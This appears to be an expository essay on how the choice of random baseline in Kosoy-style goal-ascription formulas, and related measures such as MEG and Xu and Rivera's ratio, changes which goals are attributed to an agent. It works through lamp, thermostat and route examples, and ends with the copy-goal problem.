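# How the Choice of Random Baseline Changes Which Goals Are Ascribed to an Agent

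## How a goal is scored against random behaviour

Goal ascription is the attempt to work out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. Computer scientists call their version inverse reinforcement learning, in which they search for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. But too many goals fit the same behaviour. Someone who walks to the bakery every morning may want bread, or exercise, or to be at each point of that route at that minute. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI agents, is the main author of a family of formulas for ranking such candidate goals. A goal ranks high if it is short to describe and if the agent serves it better than random behaviour would.

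In the formulas, an agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. A *history* is the record of both up to some moment. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including the many that never occur. For a thermostat, the history consists of past temperature readings and heater settings, and the policy might be "heat whenever the last reading is below 19 degrees". Each candidate goal is a *utility function* U, which gives a number to every complete course of events, with higher numbers for better ones.

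A policy does not settle what happens, because the agent does not control its observations. An *environment model* ζ, which is a probability distribution over worlds, supplies the rest. The expected utility of a policy is then the average of U over all complete courses of events h, each weighted by its probability:

EU(π) = Σₕ Pr(h | π, ζ) · U(h)

Two more ingredients are needed. The *description length* K(U), also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs U. "Count the lamps that are on" is a short program. A goal that demands one particular patternless setting of a thousand lamps takes about a thousand bits. The *baseline* ξ is a probability distribution over policies, and it stands for random behaviour. With these the *goal score* is

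score(U) = −log₂ Pr[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)] − K(U), with π′ drawn at random from ξ.

The method computes the first term by drawing many policies from the baseline and finding what share of them serve U at least as well as the observed policy does. If the share is 1 in 1,024, the agent has 10 *agency bits* with respect to U. A goal's score is its agency bits minus its description length, and the method ascribes the goal with the highest score.

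Raising 2 to the power of the score gives an equivalent form, in which each goal gets a probability:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)]

Both forms give the same ranking, but the trade-off is perhaps easier to see in this one. An extra bit of description is worth adding only if it at least halves the share of random policies that do as well as the agent. *PreDCA*, a forum write-up of Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's goal and serves it, includes both forms. Its text wrongly describes the probability as the chance that a random policy does *worse* than the agent, which would give an excellent agent a probability near 1 and hardly any agency bits. The formula beside this description has the inequality the right way round.

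### What each term rules out

Without the description-length penalty K(U), any behaviour would have a perfect explanation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) points out that one can ascribe to any policy a utility function that rewards following precisely that policy, which makes the policy optimal whatever the agent believes about the world. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from similar reasoning that nobody can ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees, largely because of the description length. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is now. The goal "be this exact table" has to contain a complete description of the table, so K(U) is enormous. Whether the penalty is large enough to rule this goal out depends on how many agency bits the goal has, which in turn depends on ξ.

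Without the baseline term, the score is just −K(U). The highest score then goes to the utility function with the shortest program, presumably a constant one that gives every course of events the same number. That function scores highest for both a chess champion and a stone, because the score no longer depends on behaviour. Requiring the agent's policy to be optimal for the goal doesn't help, because every policy is optimal for a constant goal. The baseline term addresses this problem because it is 0 for a constant goal. All random policies serve such a goal as well as the agent does, so the share that do is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

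### Three lamps

Suppose a robot passes three lamps in a row and either switches each one on or leaves it off. It observes nothing on the way, so a policy is a sequence of three choices, and there are eight possible policies. The baseline is uniform, giving each sequence probability 1/8. One candidate goal, "first lamp", assigns utility 1 if the first lamp is on and 0 otherwise. The other, "number of lamps", assigns utility 1 for each lamp that is on. The constant goal serves as a check on both. Description lengths depend on the programming language, so this example assumes 3 bits for "first lamp", 4 for "number of lamps" and 2 for the constant goal.

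The robot switches on all three lamps. Four of the eight sequences have the first lamp on, so the goal "first lamp" scores 1 agency bit. Only one sequence lights all three, so "number of lamps" scores 3 bits. If the robot had skipped the last lamp, four of the eight sequences would have lit at least as many lamps as it did, and "number of lamps" would have scored only 1 bit.

| Behaviour | First lamp | Number of lamps | Constant |
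|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| on, on, off | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

After "on, on, on", the method ascribes the goal "number of lamps". In the probability form, the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which happen to sum to one already. After "on, on, off", "number of lamps" comes last, and "first lamp" ties with wanting nothing.

So far every lamp has lit when switched on, so the environment model has not affected the scores. If the third bulb is faulty and lights only one time in ten, then for "number of lamps" the sequence "on, on, off" has expected utility 2, "on, on, on" has 2.1, and no other sequence has more than 1.1. Two of the eight sequences now do at least as well as the robot's, so its score rises from 1 agency bit to 2. This is sensible, because skipping a nearly dead lamp looks less like a failure to light lamps. However,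 the score is also 2 bits if the bulb lights nine times in ten, which is less sensible. This happens because the probability depends on how many policies rank at least as high as the observed one, and not on the margins between them, so even the slightest fault in the bulb breaks the ties.

All these scores are negative because three binary choices can supply at most 3 agency bits. With thirty lamps, all switched on, "number of lamps" scores 30 − 4 = 26, while "first lamp" stays at −2. A robot that lights only 27 of the 30 still has about 17.9 agency bits for "number of lamps", because 4,526 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible sequences do at least as well. It has the full 30 for the *copy goal*, which is 1 if behaviour matches the observed policy exactly and 0 otherwise, but that goal has a longer description. *PreDCA* uses the same difference, agency bits minus description length, to rate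 how much of an agent a program is.

### Where the formula came from

The comparison with random behaviour is more than a decade older than the full score. Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched it in *Optimization* (September 2008) and set it out at length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (October 2008). His measure applies to outcomes. It is minus log₂ of the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in preference as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure with an explicit default distribution over outcomes. In its simplest case, achieving the second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits of optimisation power. The paper favours a measure that also counts margins of utility, for the reason the faulty bulb illustrates, but does not find a satisfactory one.

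The October post already contains both steps that lead from this measure to the goal score. The first step moves from outcomes to plans. Yudkowsky remarks that, given a utility function and a plan's probable consequences, one can ask how improbably high the plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. Replacing "plan" with "policy" gives the first term of the score. The second step concerns unknown preferences, such as how anyone can know that a mind did not want the exact random-looking string produced by thirty coin flips. Yudkowsky answers with a message-length rule, under which claims about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what one observes. Wanting that exact string accounts for 30 bits of improbability, but a typical string takes about 30 bits to state, so the description gets no shorter.

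A reader objected in the comments that the measure repeats the fallacy behind p-values. It uses the probability of doing *at least* this well by chance, but evidence depends on the probability of what happened. If every real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter granted that the measure works if every number of bits is equally probable when an optimiser is present.

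That objection also applies to the probability form of the goal score, as a short derivation shows. Let q be the share of baseline policies that serve U at least as well as π. Suppose an agent with goal U follows policy π with probability ξ(π) / (q · Z), where Z is the constant that makes these probabilities sum to one for that goal. This is roughly the commenter's assumption that every number of agency bits is about equally likely. With 2^(−K(U)) as the prior, Bayes's rule then gives each goal a probability proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / (q · Z), since ξ(π) is the same for all goals and cancels. The probability form of the goal score is this same expression without Z.

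For the three lamps, Z is 1 for the constant goal, 1.5 for "first lamp" and about 2.3 for "number of lamps". Restoring Z puts the constant goal in the lead for "on, on, on", with 39 per cent against 34 for "number of lamps". Omitting Z matters little for longer behaviour. If m is the largest number of agency bits that a goal allows, the correction is at most log₂(1 + m · ln 2) bits, which for thirty lamps is about 4.4 bits against a score of 26. The assumption about agents matters more, because someone who knows roughly how capable the agent is should not treat all numbers of bits alike.

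Kosoy combined the two terms in 2020, in a forum post on whether behaviour alone can reveal goals. She first considered two definitions that fail. Calling a policy goal-directed when it is optimal for *some* goal and *some* beliefs is uninformative, for the reason already given. Requiring the policy to be much more complex than the goal U and beliefs ζ that explain it also fails, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes the policy in only about K(U) + K(ζ) bits, so an optimal policy can never be much more complex than its explanation. Her first solution was to count computing time and memory as well as description length, since an optimal policy can have a short description but take a great deal of computation to run.

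She then found that the definition also works with description length alone. The beliefs in question can be close to the Solomonoff prior, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and which no program can compute, so the short phrase no longer yields a program for the policy. In this version a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

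K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here D(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the beliefs depart from the Solomonoff prior ζ₀. Rearranging the formula shows that g is at most the length of the shortest program that does as well as the agent, minus the description length of the goal, minus a penalty for beliefs that depart from ζ₀. Apart from that penalty, the bound has the same form as the goal score, but with how long a program must be to do this well in place of how improbable it is to do this well. Kosoy noted that if the goal and beliefs are fixed, the policy is treated as the outcome, and each policy gets a weight that halves with every bit of complexity, the result is essentially Yudkowsky's measure. So the earliest version of the joined formula already had a non-uniform baseline, which favoured simple policies.

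The explicit ξ dates from November 2021, when Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that reason about the universe from outside and must locate themselves within it. Their Definition 1.6 gives the "physicalist intelligence" of a program G. Stripped of some notation, it reads

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G*)], with π drawn at random from ξ,

where G* is the policy that G actually carries out and L is the expected loss under ζ. The inequality points the other way because a lower loss is better. Kosoy and Appel call ξ the "baseline policy mixture" and add, in a single sentence, that it makes sense to choose both ξ and ζ as simplicity priors, meaning distributions that favour what is short to describe. The definition has no K(U) in it, because it rates a program against a loss function that somebody has already specified.

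Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which applies the definition to AI safety, also penalises complex goals. It aims to build an AI that identifies its user, infers that person's utility function and acts to maximise it, without anybody having to write the function down. The AI first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Infinitely many programs would produce the behaviour of any one precursor, so the AI picks the program and goal for which agency bits minus description length is greatest. It then narrows the precursors down to the likely user by asking which of them were in close causal contact with it at start-up and have a number of agency bits in the human range. That last test uses the knowledge of the agent's capability that the probability form leaves out, but uses it to choose among agents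 rather than goals. The AI considers only the user as they were before it started running, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind.

This proposal uses the goal score to derive the objective of a possibly very powerful machine from a person's behaviour, so an error in the score would become an error in what the machine pursues. Kosoy suspected that the inferred utility function is somewhat ambiguous whenever the agent is imperfect, as people are, and hoped to settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. By 2023 she had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also contains a newer agency measure, ADAM.

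### The three free choices

Applying the score requires an environment model, which evidence about the world can help us choose. Three other inputs are harder to settle by observation, and the lamp example shows that each of them can change the result.

A goal's score depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a household that leaves each lamp on nine times in ten. Chance alone then lights all three lamps with probability 0.729, the agency bits for "number of lamps" fall from 3 to about 0.46, and the constant goal gets the highest score. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so any figure for how hard it was depends on an assumption about what would have happened by default.

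Even with a uniform baseline, the score depends on which actions are listed. If each lamp gets a third setting, "flicker", that counts as off, there are 27 possible sequences instead of eight. The robot that lights every lamp then has 4.75 agency bits for "number of lamps" instead of 3, and its score rises from −1 to 0.75, although it behaves the same way.

The last choice is the reference machine, the programming language in which K(U) is measured. In a language with a one-bit command for "first lamp", that goal scores 1 − 1 = 0 after "on, on, on", which is higher than the −1 for "number of lamps". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that description lengths change only by a bounded amount from one language to another. The same bound applies to all goals, but it can be larger than the difference between the scores of the two goals being compared.

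## Random actions, random paths and random policies

The robot with the three lamps observes nothing, so a uniform baseline gives the same number of agency bits whether it draws actions, action sequences or policies. These procedures can give very different numbers when an agent reacts to what it observes.

Drawing an action uniformly and independently at every history gives the same baseline as drawing uniformly from all complete deterministic policies. Suppose an agent could face N different histories and has A actions to choose from at each. A deterministic policy fixes one action for every history, so there are A^N such policies. Drawing the actions separately produces any particular policy with probability (1/A)^N, so all the policies are equally likely. The results start to differ when one compares single runs instead of policies, or when the random policies cannot respond to the whole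 history.

### A thermostat with ten steps

At each of ten steps, a thermostat reads "cold" or "warm" with equal probability, independently of everything before. It then either heats or stays off, and the correct action is to heat when the reading is cold and stay off when it is warm. The goal "every step" assigns utility 1 for each correct action, while the goal "first step" assigns utility 1 only for a correct first action. The thermostat always acts correctly, so it achieves the maximum utility under both goals.

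The simplest comparison uses a single run. Given the ten readings that occurred, only one of the 2^10 possible action sequences is correct at every step, so the thermostat has 10 agency bits for "every step". Half of the sequences have a correct first action, which gives 1 bit for "first step".

The random baseline can also draw from policies without memory, which respond only to the current reading. There are four: the perfect policy, its reverse, "always heat" and "always off". Only the perfect policy is always correct, so "every step" gets 2 bits. It is also the only one certain to be correct at the first step, since the first reading may be cold or warm, so "first step" gets 2 bits as well.

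A complete policy can respond differently to every sequence of readings. There are 2 possible sequences after the first reading, 4 after the second and 1,024 after the tenth, or 2^11 − 2 = 2,046 in all. Each of them can occur, and a wrong choice at any of them lowers the expected utility. A random policy therefore has to make 2,046 correct choices to match the thermostat, and "every step" gets 2,046 bits. "First step" depends on two of those choices and gets 2 bits. (Formally, a policy also covers histories in which the thermostat took actions that it would never take. Choices there do not affect expected utility, so they add no bits.)

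| What the baseline draws | Every step | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action sequences in one run | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Policies without memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete policies | 2,046 | 2 | 1,024 |

Suppose the shortest program for "every step" is d bits longer than the one for "first step". With single runs, "every step" scores higher if d is below 9. With complete policies, it scores higher if d is below 2,044, which is surely the case. Without memory, both goals have the same number of agency bits, so the one with the shorter description scores higher regardless of how the thermostat behaves later.

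The result is odder in the last column, where a uniform baseline over complete policies favours "last step" over "first step" by 1,022 bits simply because more things could have happened by the last step. Being correct at the last step is no harder for the thermostat than being correct at the first, and the descriptions of the two goals differ by little more than a number.

The goal score compares the expected utilities of policies, so the single-run figures strictly belong to a different measure, closer to Yudkowsky's measure for outcomes. But an observer normally sees only one run. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) divides the uncertainty about a goal that remains after a run into two parts, one because several goals may lead to the same policy and the other because several policies may lead to the same run. A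 run therefore can't reveal more about the goal than about the policy. If all complete thermostat policies are equally likely beforehand, one run reveals 10 bits about the policy and leaves 2,036 bits unknown. To claim 2,046 agency bits, the observer must also know what the thermostat would have done at all the other histories, for instance from its program.

### Why random policies are nearly all average

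A random complete policy makes 2,046 independent choices, and its expected utility averages over them. At step t there are 2^t possible sequences of readings, each with probability 2^(−t). The policy's chance of being correct at that step is thus the average of 2^t coin flips, which has variance ¼ · 2^(−t). Adding the ten steps gives

Var[EU(π′)] = ¼ · (½ + ¼ + … + 1/1,024) ≈ ¼.

For "every step", the expected utilities of random complete policies have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. The number of correct actions in a random run also has a mean of 5, but its standard deviation is about 1.6. The expected utilities of random policies without memory have a standard deviation of about 3.5, because half of these policies are either always right or always wrong.

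The standard deviation for complete policies stays below half a step however long the thermostat runs, because the later steps average over so many histories that they add almost nothing to it. A thermostat that runs for 1,000 steps and is correct 51 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 510. A single run with 510 correct actions is unremarkable, at about 1.9 bits. Against policies without memory, the thermostat has 2 bits. Against complete policies, its expected utility is 20 standard deviations above the mean, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far sums of independent variables stray from their mean, gives it at least 288 agency bits. The figure is this high because hardly any random policy averages even 51 per cent correct across so many histories.

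The choice of random baseline can change which goal is ascribed to an agent. For example, a ten-step thermostat might always act correctly at the first step and flip a coin at every later one. The goal "first step" describes it exactly. Its expected number of correct actions is 5.5, which is one standard deviation above the mean for complete policies, and about 16.5 per cent of complete policies do at least as well. "Every step" therefore gets 2.6 bits, against 2 bits for "first step". If the two descriptions are equally long, the method ascribes "every step" to a thermostat that acts correctly by design only at the first step and at random at the other nine. If the baseline is policies without memory, the two goals tie at 2 bits each. With single runs, the result depends on the coin flips. "Every step" gets 0.7 bits if the run contains five correct actions and 1.4 if it contains six, while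 "first step" always gets 1.

### Policies that flip coins

The formula still works when the *observed* policy is stochastic, as with the coin-flipping thermostat, because a stochastic policy has an expected utility like any other. A stochastic *baseline* is harder to handle, and there are two quite different ways to set one up.

One option is to let ξ consist of a single policy that flips a coin at every step. This produces the same distribution over runs as drawing a complete deterministic policy and then following it, but it affects the goal score differently. The coin-flipping policy has a single expected utility, 5 correct steps, which already averages over the coin flips. Every draw from ξ returns this same policy, so the probability that a draw does at least as well as the agent is either 1 or 0. A thermostat with an expected 5 correct steps or fewer has 0 agency bits, while one with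 an expected 5.1 has infinitely many, as does a perfect one. Every goal that the agent serves better than the coin-flipping policy does would then have an infinite score, and the description lengths would no longer matter. The "baseline policy mixture" in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is not a single blended policy of this kind.

The other way is to draw the probabilities themselves. For a thermostat without memory, one could draw its chances of acting correctly when cold and when warm independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A perfect thermostat needs both chances to be exactly 1, which has probability zero, so its agency bits are again infinite. The same happens under any continuous distribution whenever a goal has a uniquely optimal policy. Imperfect agents get finite values. If a thermostat errs with probability ε (up to one half) on each reading, the share of random policies that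 do at least as well is 2ε², which gives 12.3 bits for an error rate of 1 in 100 and 18.9 bits for 1 in 1,000.

With complete policies and small enough errors, each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds about 6.6 bits for "first step" and about 6,800 for "every step". The goals' bit counts therefore move further apart as the thermostat improves, but all of them become infinite when it makes no errors. Drawing the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 is only one option, and random weights in a neural network, for example, would give them a different distribution.

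Restricting the baseline to deterministic policies avoids both problems when there are finitely many histories and actions. It also doesn't exclude any policy that outperforms every deterministic one, because a stochastic policy's expected utility is an average over deterministic policies, at least one of which must do as well as the average.

A single random agent remains useful if one measures the distance from it instead of a probability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define

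GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the agent's expected return on a task, R₀ is the expected return of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, and R_c is the best return that an agent with the same capabilities could achieve. A thermostat that could be perfect but averages 8 correct steps scores (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. Complete policies, policies without memory and random runs all average 5, so this score does not depend on which of them one draws. The cost is that it ignores how hard a goal is to serve by chance. The perfect thermostat scores 1 for "every step" and 1 for "first step".

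That is not a drawback for the paper's purpose, which was to measure how fully language models pursue a goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in a simulated world of blocks and estimated their capabilities from subtasks. Most models scored below 1, and they measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Even here, "random" needed interpreting. The simulated baseline for building the tallest possible two-block tower is the height of two randomly selected blocks, which amounts to a uniform draw over finished towers. An agent that issued random commands would presumably leave many towers unbuilt. Using its lower return as the baseline would raise the score of every model that falls short of its own capabilities.

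The more recent *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no random agent. It measures the share of optimal moves GPT-OSS-20B makes when walking through grids to a goal square. This share fell as the grids got larger and as they filled with walls. Chance probably accounts for part of the decline with more walls. A random walker would be right about half the time in an open grid, where two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, but only a quarter of the time in a maze with one route. We should therefore expect some decline even if the model pursues the goal equally hard in both.

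### Counting routes or counting turns

The thermostat has two actions at every step and always runs for ten steps. Within a run, choosing each action uniformly at random therefore gives the same distribution as choosing a whole action sequence uniformly at random. On a road network the two distributions differ, because some routes pass through more junctions than others.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction a driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives route 3 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while a model that assigns probabilities to whole routes gives each of them a third. The turn-by-turn probabilities also change for the trip back from B to A, although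 the roads are the same.

Drawing uniformly from complete policies gives the same probabilities as the turn-by-turn model. There are two junctions with two options each, so there are four policies, and two of them take route 3. Those two differ only in what they would do at the second junction, which they never reach.

To see the effect on goals, suppose that the shared road splits into seven routes instead of two, and that a driver takes the direct road. Let the goal "take the direct road" need two bits more description than the constant goal. If the baseline draws routes, one in eight is the direct road, so the goal has 3 agency bits and beats the constant goal by 1. If the baseline draws turns, or complete policies, the direct road has probability one half. The goal then has 1 agency bit and loses to the constant goal by 1. The driver either wants to take the direct road or wants nothing,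 depending on whether routes or turns are uniform. (Listing the same turn twice would shift the probabilities in a similar way.)

Ziebart and colleagues preferred to assign probabilities to whole routes. They point out that in the turn-by-turn model, the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable one, and policies with equal expected reward can have different probabilities. Their model assumes that a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and it learns the rewards from drivers' trips. They had data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route driven, against 77.3 per cent for the turn-by-turn model.

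The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from drivers who were trying to get somewhere. With all rewards set to zero, one model makes all routes equally likely and the other makes all available turns equally likely. How well the models predict purposeful driving is at best indirect evidence about which of these correctly describes driving without a purpose.

### Predicting better than a uniform guess

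Later work turned the maximum entropy approach into a measure of how goal-directed a policy is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the idea that a goal is worth ascribing to the extent that it helps to predict behaviour. For every level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. When the agent can observe the full state of its environment, these policies form a single family π_β. The parameter β stands for the agent's rationality: at β = 0 the policy is uniform, and as β grows it approaches optimal play. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is then

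MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | hₜ) − log(1/A) ) ],

where aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is what the agent knows at that point, A is the number of actions, and the expectation is over runs of the observed policy π. The second logarithm belongs to someone who predicts every action by a uniform guess. MEG is therefore the amount by which the goal improves on uniform guessing.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 in natural logarithms, or 1 bit. One that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19, or about 0.28 bits.

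For the perfect thermostat, MEG is 10 bits for "every step" and 1 bit for "first step", the same as with single runs. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG cannot exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions available at each step, which here is 10 bits. The formula covers complete policies but weights each history by how often it occurs. A choice that arises once in 1,024 runs therefore contributes 1/1,024 of a bit, whereas under a uniform draw of complete policies it contributes a whole bit.

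The weighting also removes the two strange results above. The thermostat that is correct 51 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps has a MEG of about 0.3 bits instead of at least 288. The thermostat that is reliable only at the first step has a MEG of 1 bit for "first step" and 0.07 bits for "every step", which is the order in which most people would rank these goals.

But MEG gives a policy that does as badly as possible the same value as one that does as well as possible, because both are equally predictable. A thermostat that always heats when warm would get 10 bits under MEG for "every step", whereas the goal score gives it 0 agency bits. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than random could be given a negative value. MEG also counts only visited histories, so two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different values if that move leads them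 into different parts of the environment.

MEG also has no penalty for long descriptions, and an experiment in CliffWorld shows how much this can matter. CliffWorld is a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each size. MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. As a goal becomes easier, more policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent pursues it.

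They then used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest MEG. This value stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better. So with four goal squares, the best-fitting goal is narrower than the one the policy was optimal for, and its MEG is higher by 16.5 nats, or about 24 bits. Subtracting each goal's description length from its MEG would favor the true goal only if the narrower goal's description were at least that much longer.

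### Random rewards instead of random actions

The baselines so far draw behaviour directly. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also draw goals at random and look at the behaviour that would best achieve them. They use three sampling methods. *Uniform policy sampling* draws an action for each state of the environment, so its policies depend only on the current state. *Uniform reward sampling* draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, then takes an optimal or nearly optimal policy for those rewards. *Uniform sparsity sampling* does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states or transitions. Sparse rewards have the same role here as short descriptions in Kosoy's formula.

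The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π) = Pr[π | random rewards] / Pr[π | random actions].

This rates the policy as a whole and does not pick out a goal. It uses the probability of the policy itself rather than the probability of doing at least as well as that policy, so the objection about p-values does not apply.

If we draw a random reward for every combination of reading and action for the thermostat without memory, heating and staying off are equally likely to be the better action for each reading. Each of the four policies is therefore optimal a quarter of the time. Each also has a probability of one quarter under random actions, so G is 1 for all four, and the perfect thermostat looks no more goal-directed than "always heat".

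G can differ from 1 only in environments where some behaviour serves many goals. Xu and Rivera found much the same in simulation. When they generated environments with random transitions and solved them for 10,000 random reward functions, the optimal policies were spread almost uniformly. Optimal and random policies differed usably in environments where every state has an action that leads back to that state. Policies that are optimal for random rewards take these self-loops less often than random policies do, and a simple classifier could use this to tell the two apart.

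Xu and Rivera also worried that random actions might be too easy to distinguish from goal-directed policies. If a classifier can always tell them apart, its estimates are close to 0 or 1, and the ratio becomes numerically unstable. They suggest estimating the ratio in stages, from random actions to random rewards and then from random rewards to sparse rewards, and multiplying the results. The intermediate stage cancels out of the product, so this makes the estimate more stable without changing what it measures.

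Using random rewards as the baseline changes the result. Xu and Rivera trained policies on the ordinary reward of Taxi, a small game in which a cab picks up a passenger and drops them off. Their classifiers rated these policies as strongly goal-directed when the baseline was random actions, but gave the same kind of policy ratings near zero when the baseline was random rewards and the alternative was sparse rewards.

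The paper rightly calls these tests inconclusive. Altering 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the cab got stuck in loops hardly changed the ratings.

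## Why uniform baselines favour the goal of copying the agent

We could explain someone's walk to the bakery every morning by saying that they want only to be at each point on the route at the exact minute they reach it. This is a copy goal, which only an exact match to the behaviour satisfies. Under a uniform baseline, it outscores most other goals if the behaviour goes on for long enough, even though hardly anyone would accept it as an account of what the walker wants.

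Suppose an agent observes nothing and acts T times, with N options each time. Only one of the N^T equally likely action sequences matches the agent's own, so the copy goal has

−log₂(1/N^T) = T · log₂ N agency bits.

No goal can have more, since the agent's own sequence always counts among those that do at least as well as the agent.

The copy goal need not have a long description. A program for it can contain the program for the policy, run that program alongside the record of what happened, and output 0 at the first mismatch. Its length is at most K(π) + c, where c is the length of the comparison routine. Therefore

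score(copy) ≥ T · log₂ N − K(π) − c.

If the agent runs a fixed program, K(π) doesn't depend on T, because the same program produces all the actions, however many there are. The first term grows with every action and the others stay the same, so the score grows without limit.

A rival goal U can still win by being shorter. Let M be the number of sequences that serve U at least as well as the agent's. U then has log₂ M fewer agency bits than the copy goal, and the copy goal scores higher exactly when

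log₂ M > K(copy) − K(U).

The robot that lit 27 of 30 lamps illustrates both outcomes. For "number of lamps", M is 4,526, so the copy goal has 12.1 more agency bits. Its description must specify which three lamps stay off. If they follow no pattern, picking them out from the 4,060 possible combinations takes 12.0 bits, and the few extra bits for the copy goal's comparison routine put "number of lamps" ahead. But if the robot skips every tenth lamp, adding "except every tenth" might take only 6 bits. The copy goal is then ahead by about 6 bits, and the method ascribes to the robot the goal of keeping every tenth lamp off.

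### A question about PreDCA

A reader of *PreDCA* asked in the comments which distribution the random policies come from, then raised this problem. If the distribution is uniform over all action sequences, and a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain, the AI would seem to conclude that the person's goal is to act exactly as a copy of that brain would. The reader was unsure whether this was plausible.

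One answer was that the baseline is some kind of simplicity prior, which makes simple policies likelier. A longer reply agreed with the reader and doubted that the assumption about bits was necessary. It argued that specifying one more action adds one symbol to the program for the goal, so K(U) rises by 1, while the share of random policies that do as well falls by a factor of N. The probability form of the score, 2^(−K(U)) divided by that share, would then be multiplied by N/2 with each action, so it would grow without limit when there are more than two options.

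This arithmetic is wrong, because K counts bits and one bit can distinguish only two actions. Specifying one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, so the factor is

2^(−log₂ N) · N = 1.

A literal list of actions, however long, therefore does slightly worse than break even, because the program also has to mark where the list ends. If an agent's behaviour has no description shorter than such a list, its copy goal scores about zero or less, much like the constant goal.

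So the reader's assumption is needed. The gain is unlimited because the brain has a finite description that generates any number of actions. The copy goal's score becomes positive roughly when T · log₂ N exceeds the length of that description. With two options this is the reader's condition, and with more options it takes fewer actions. A positive score means only that the copy goal beats wanting nothing. To be ascribed, it must also beat goals such as "buy bread", which takes more actions the better the person serves those goals.

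### How long a simple goal stays ahead

Suppose an agent has four options at each step, one of which is correct, and the simple goal counts correct actions. The agent is correct 90 per cent of the time. Per step, log₂ M is then about

H(0.1) + 0.1 · log₂ 3 = 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits,

where H(ε) = −ε · log₂ ε − (1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε). The first part is the information needed to say where the errors fall, and the second part says which of the three wrong actions the agent took. The copy goal earns 2 bits a step and the simple goal earns 2 − 0.63 = 1.37.

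If the copy goal costs 1,000 bits more to describe, it overtakes the simple goal after about 1,000 / 0.63 ≈ 1,600 steps. After 10,000 steps it leads by more than 5,000 bits. A more reliable agent only delays this:

| Wrong actions | Simple goal, bits per step | Copy goal, bits per step | Copy goal overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 2 | 1,600 steps |
| 1% | 1.90 | 2 | 10,400 steps |
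| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2 | 77,000 steps |

At one action a second, 77,000 steps take less than a day.

The simple goal also takes some time to overtake the constant goal of wanting nothing. Suppose its description is 20 bits longer than the constant goal's. After ten steps, nine of them correct, it has 15 agency bits and ranks below the constant goal. After twenty steps, 18 of them correct, it has 29 and ranks above it. Of these three goals, the simple one comes first from some point before step twenty until about step 1,600. An observer who keeps watching after that gets the wrong answer despite having more evidence.

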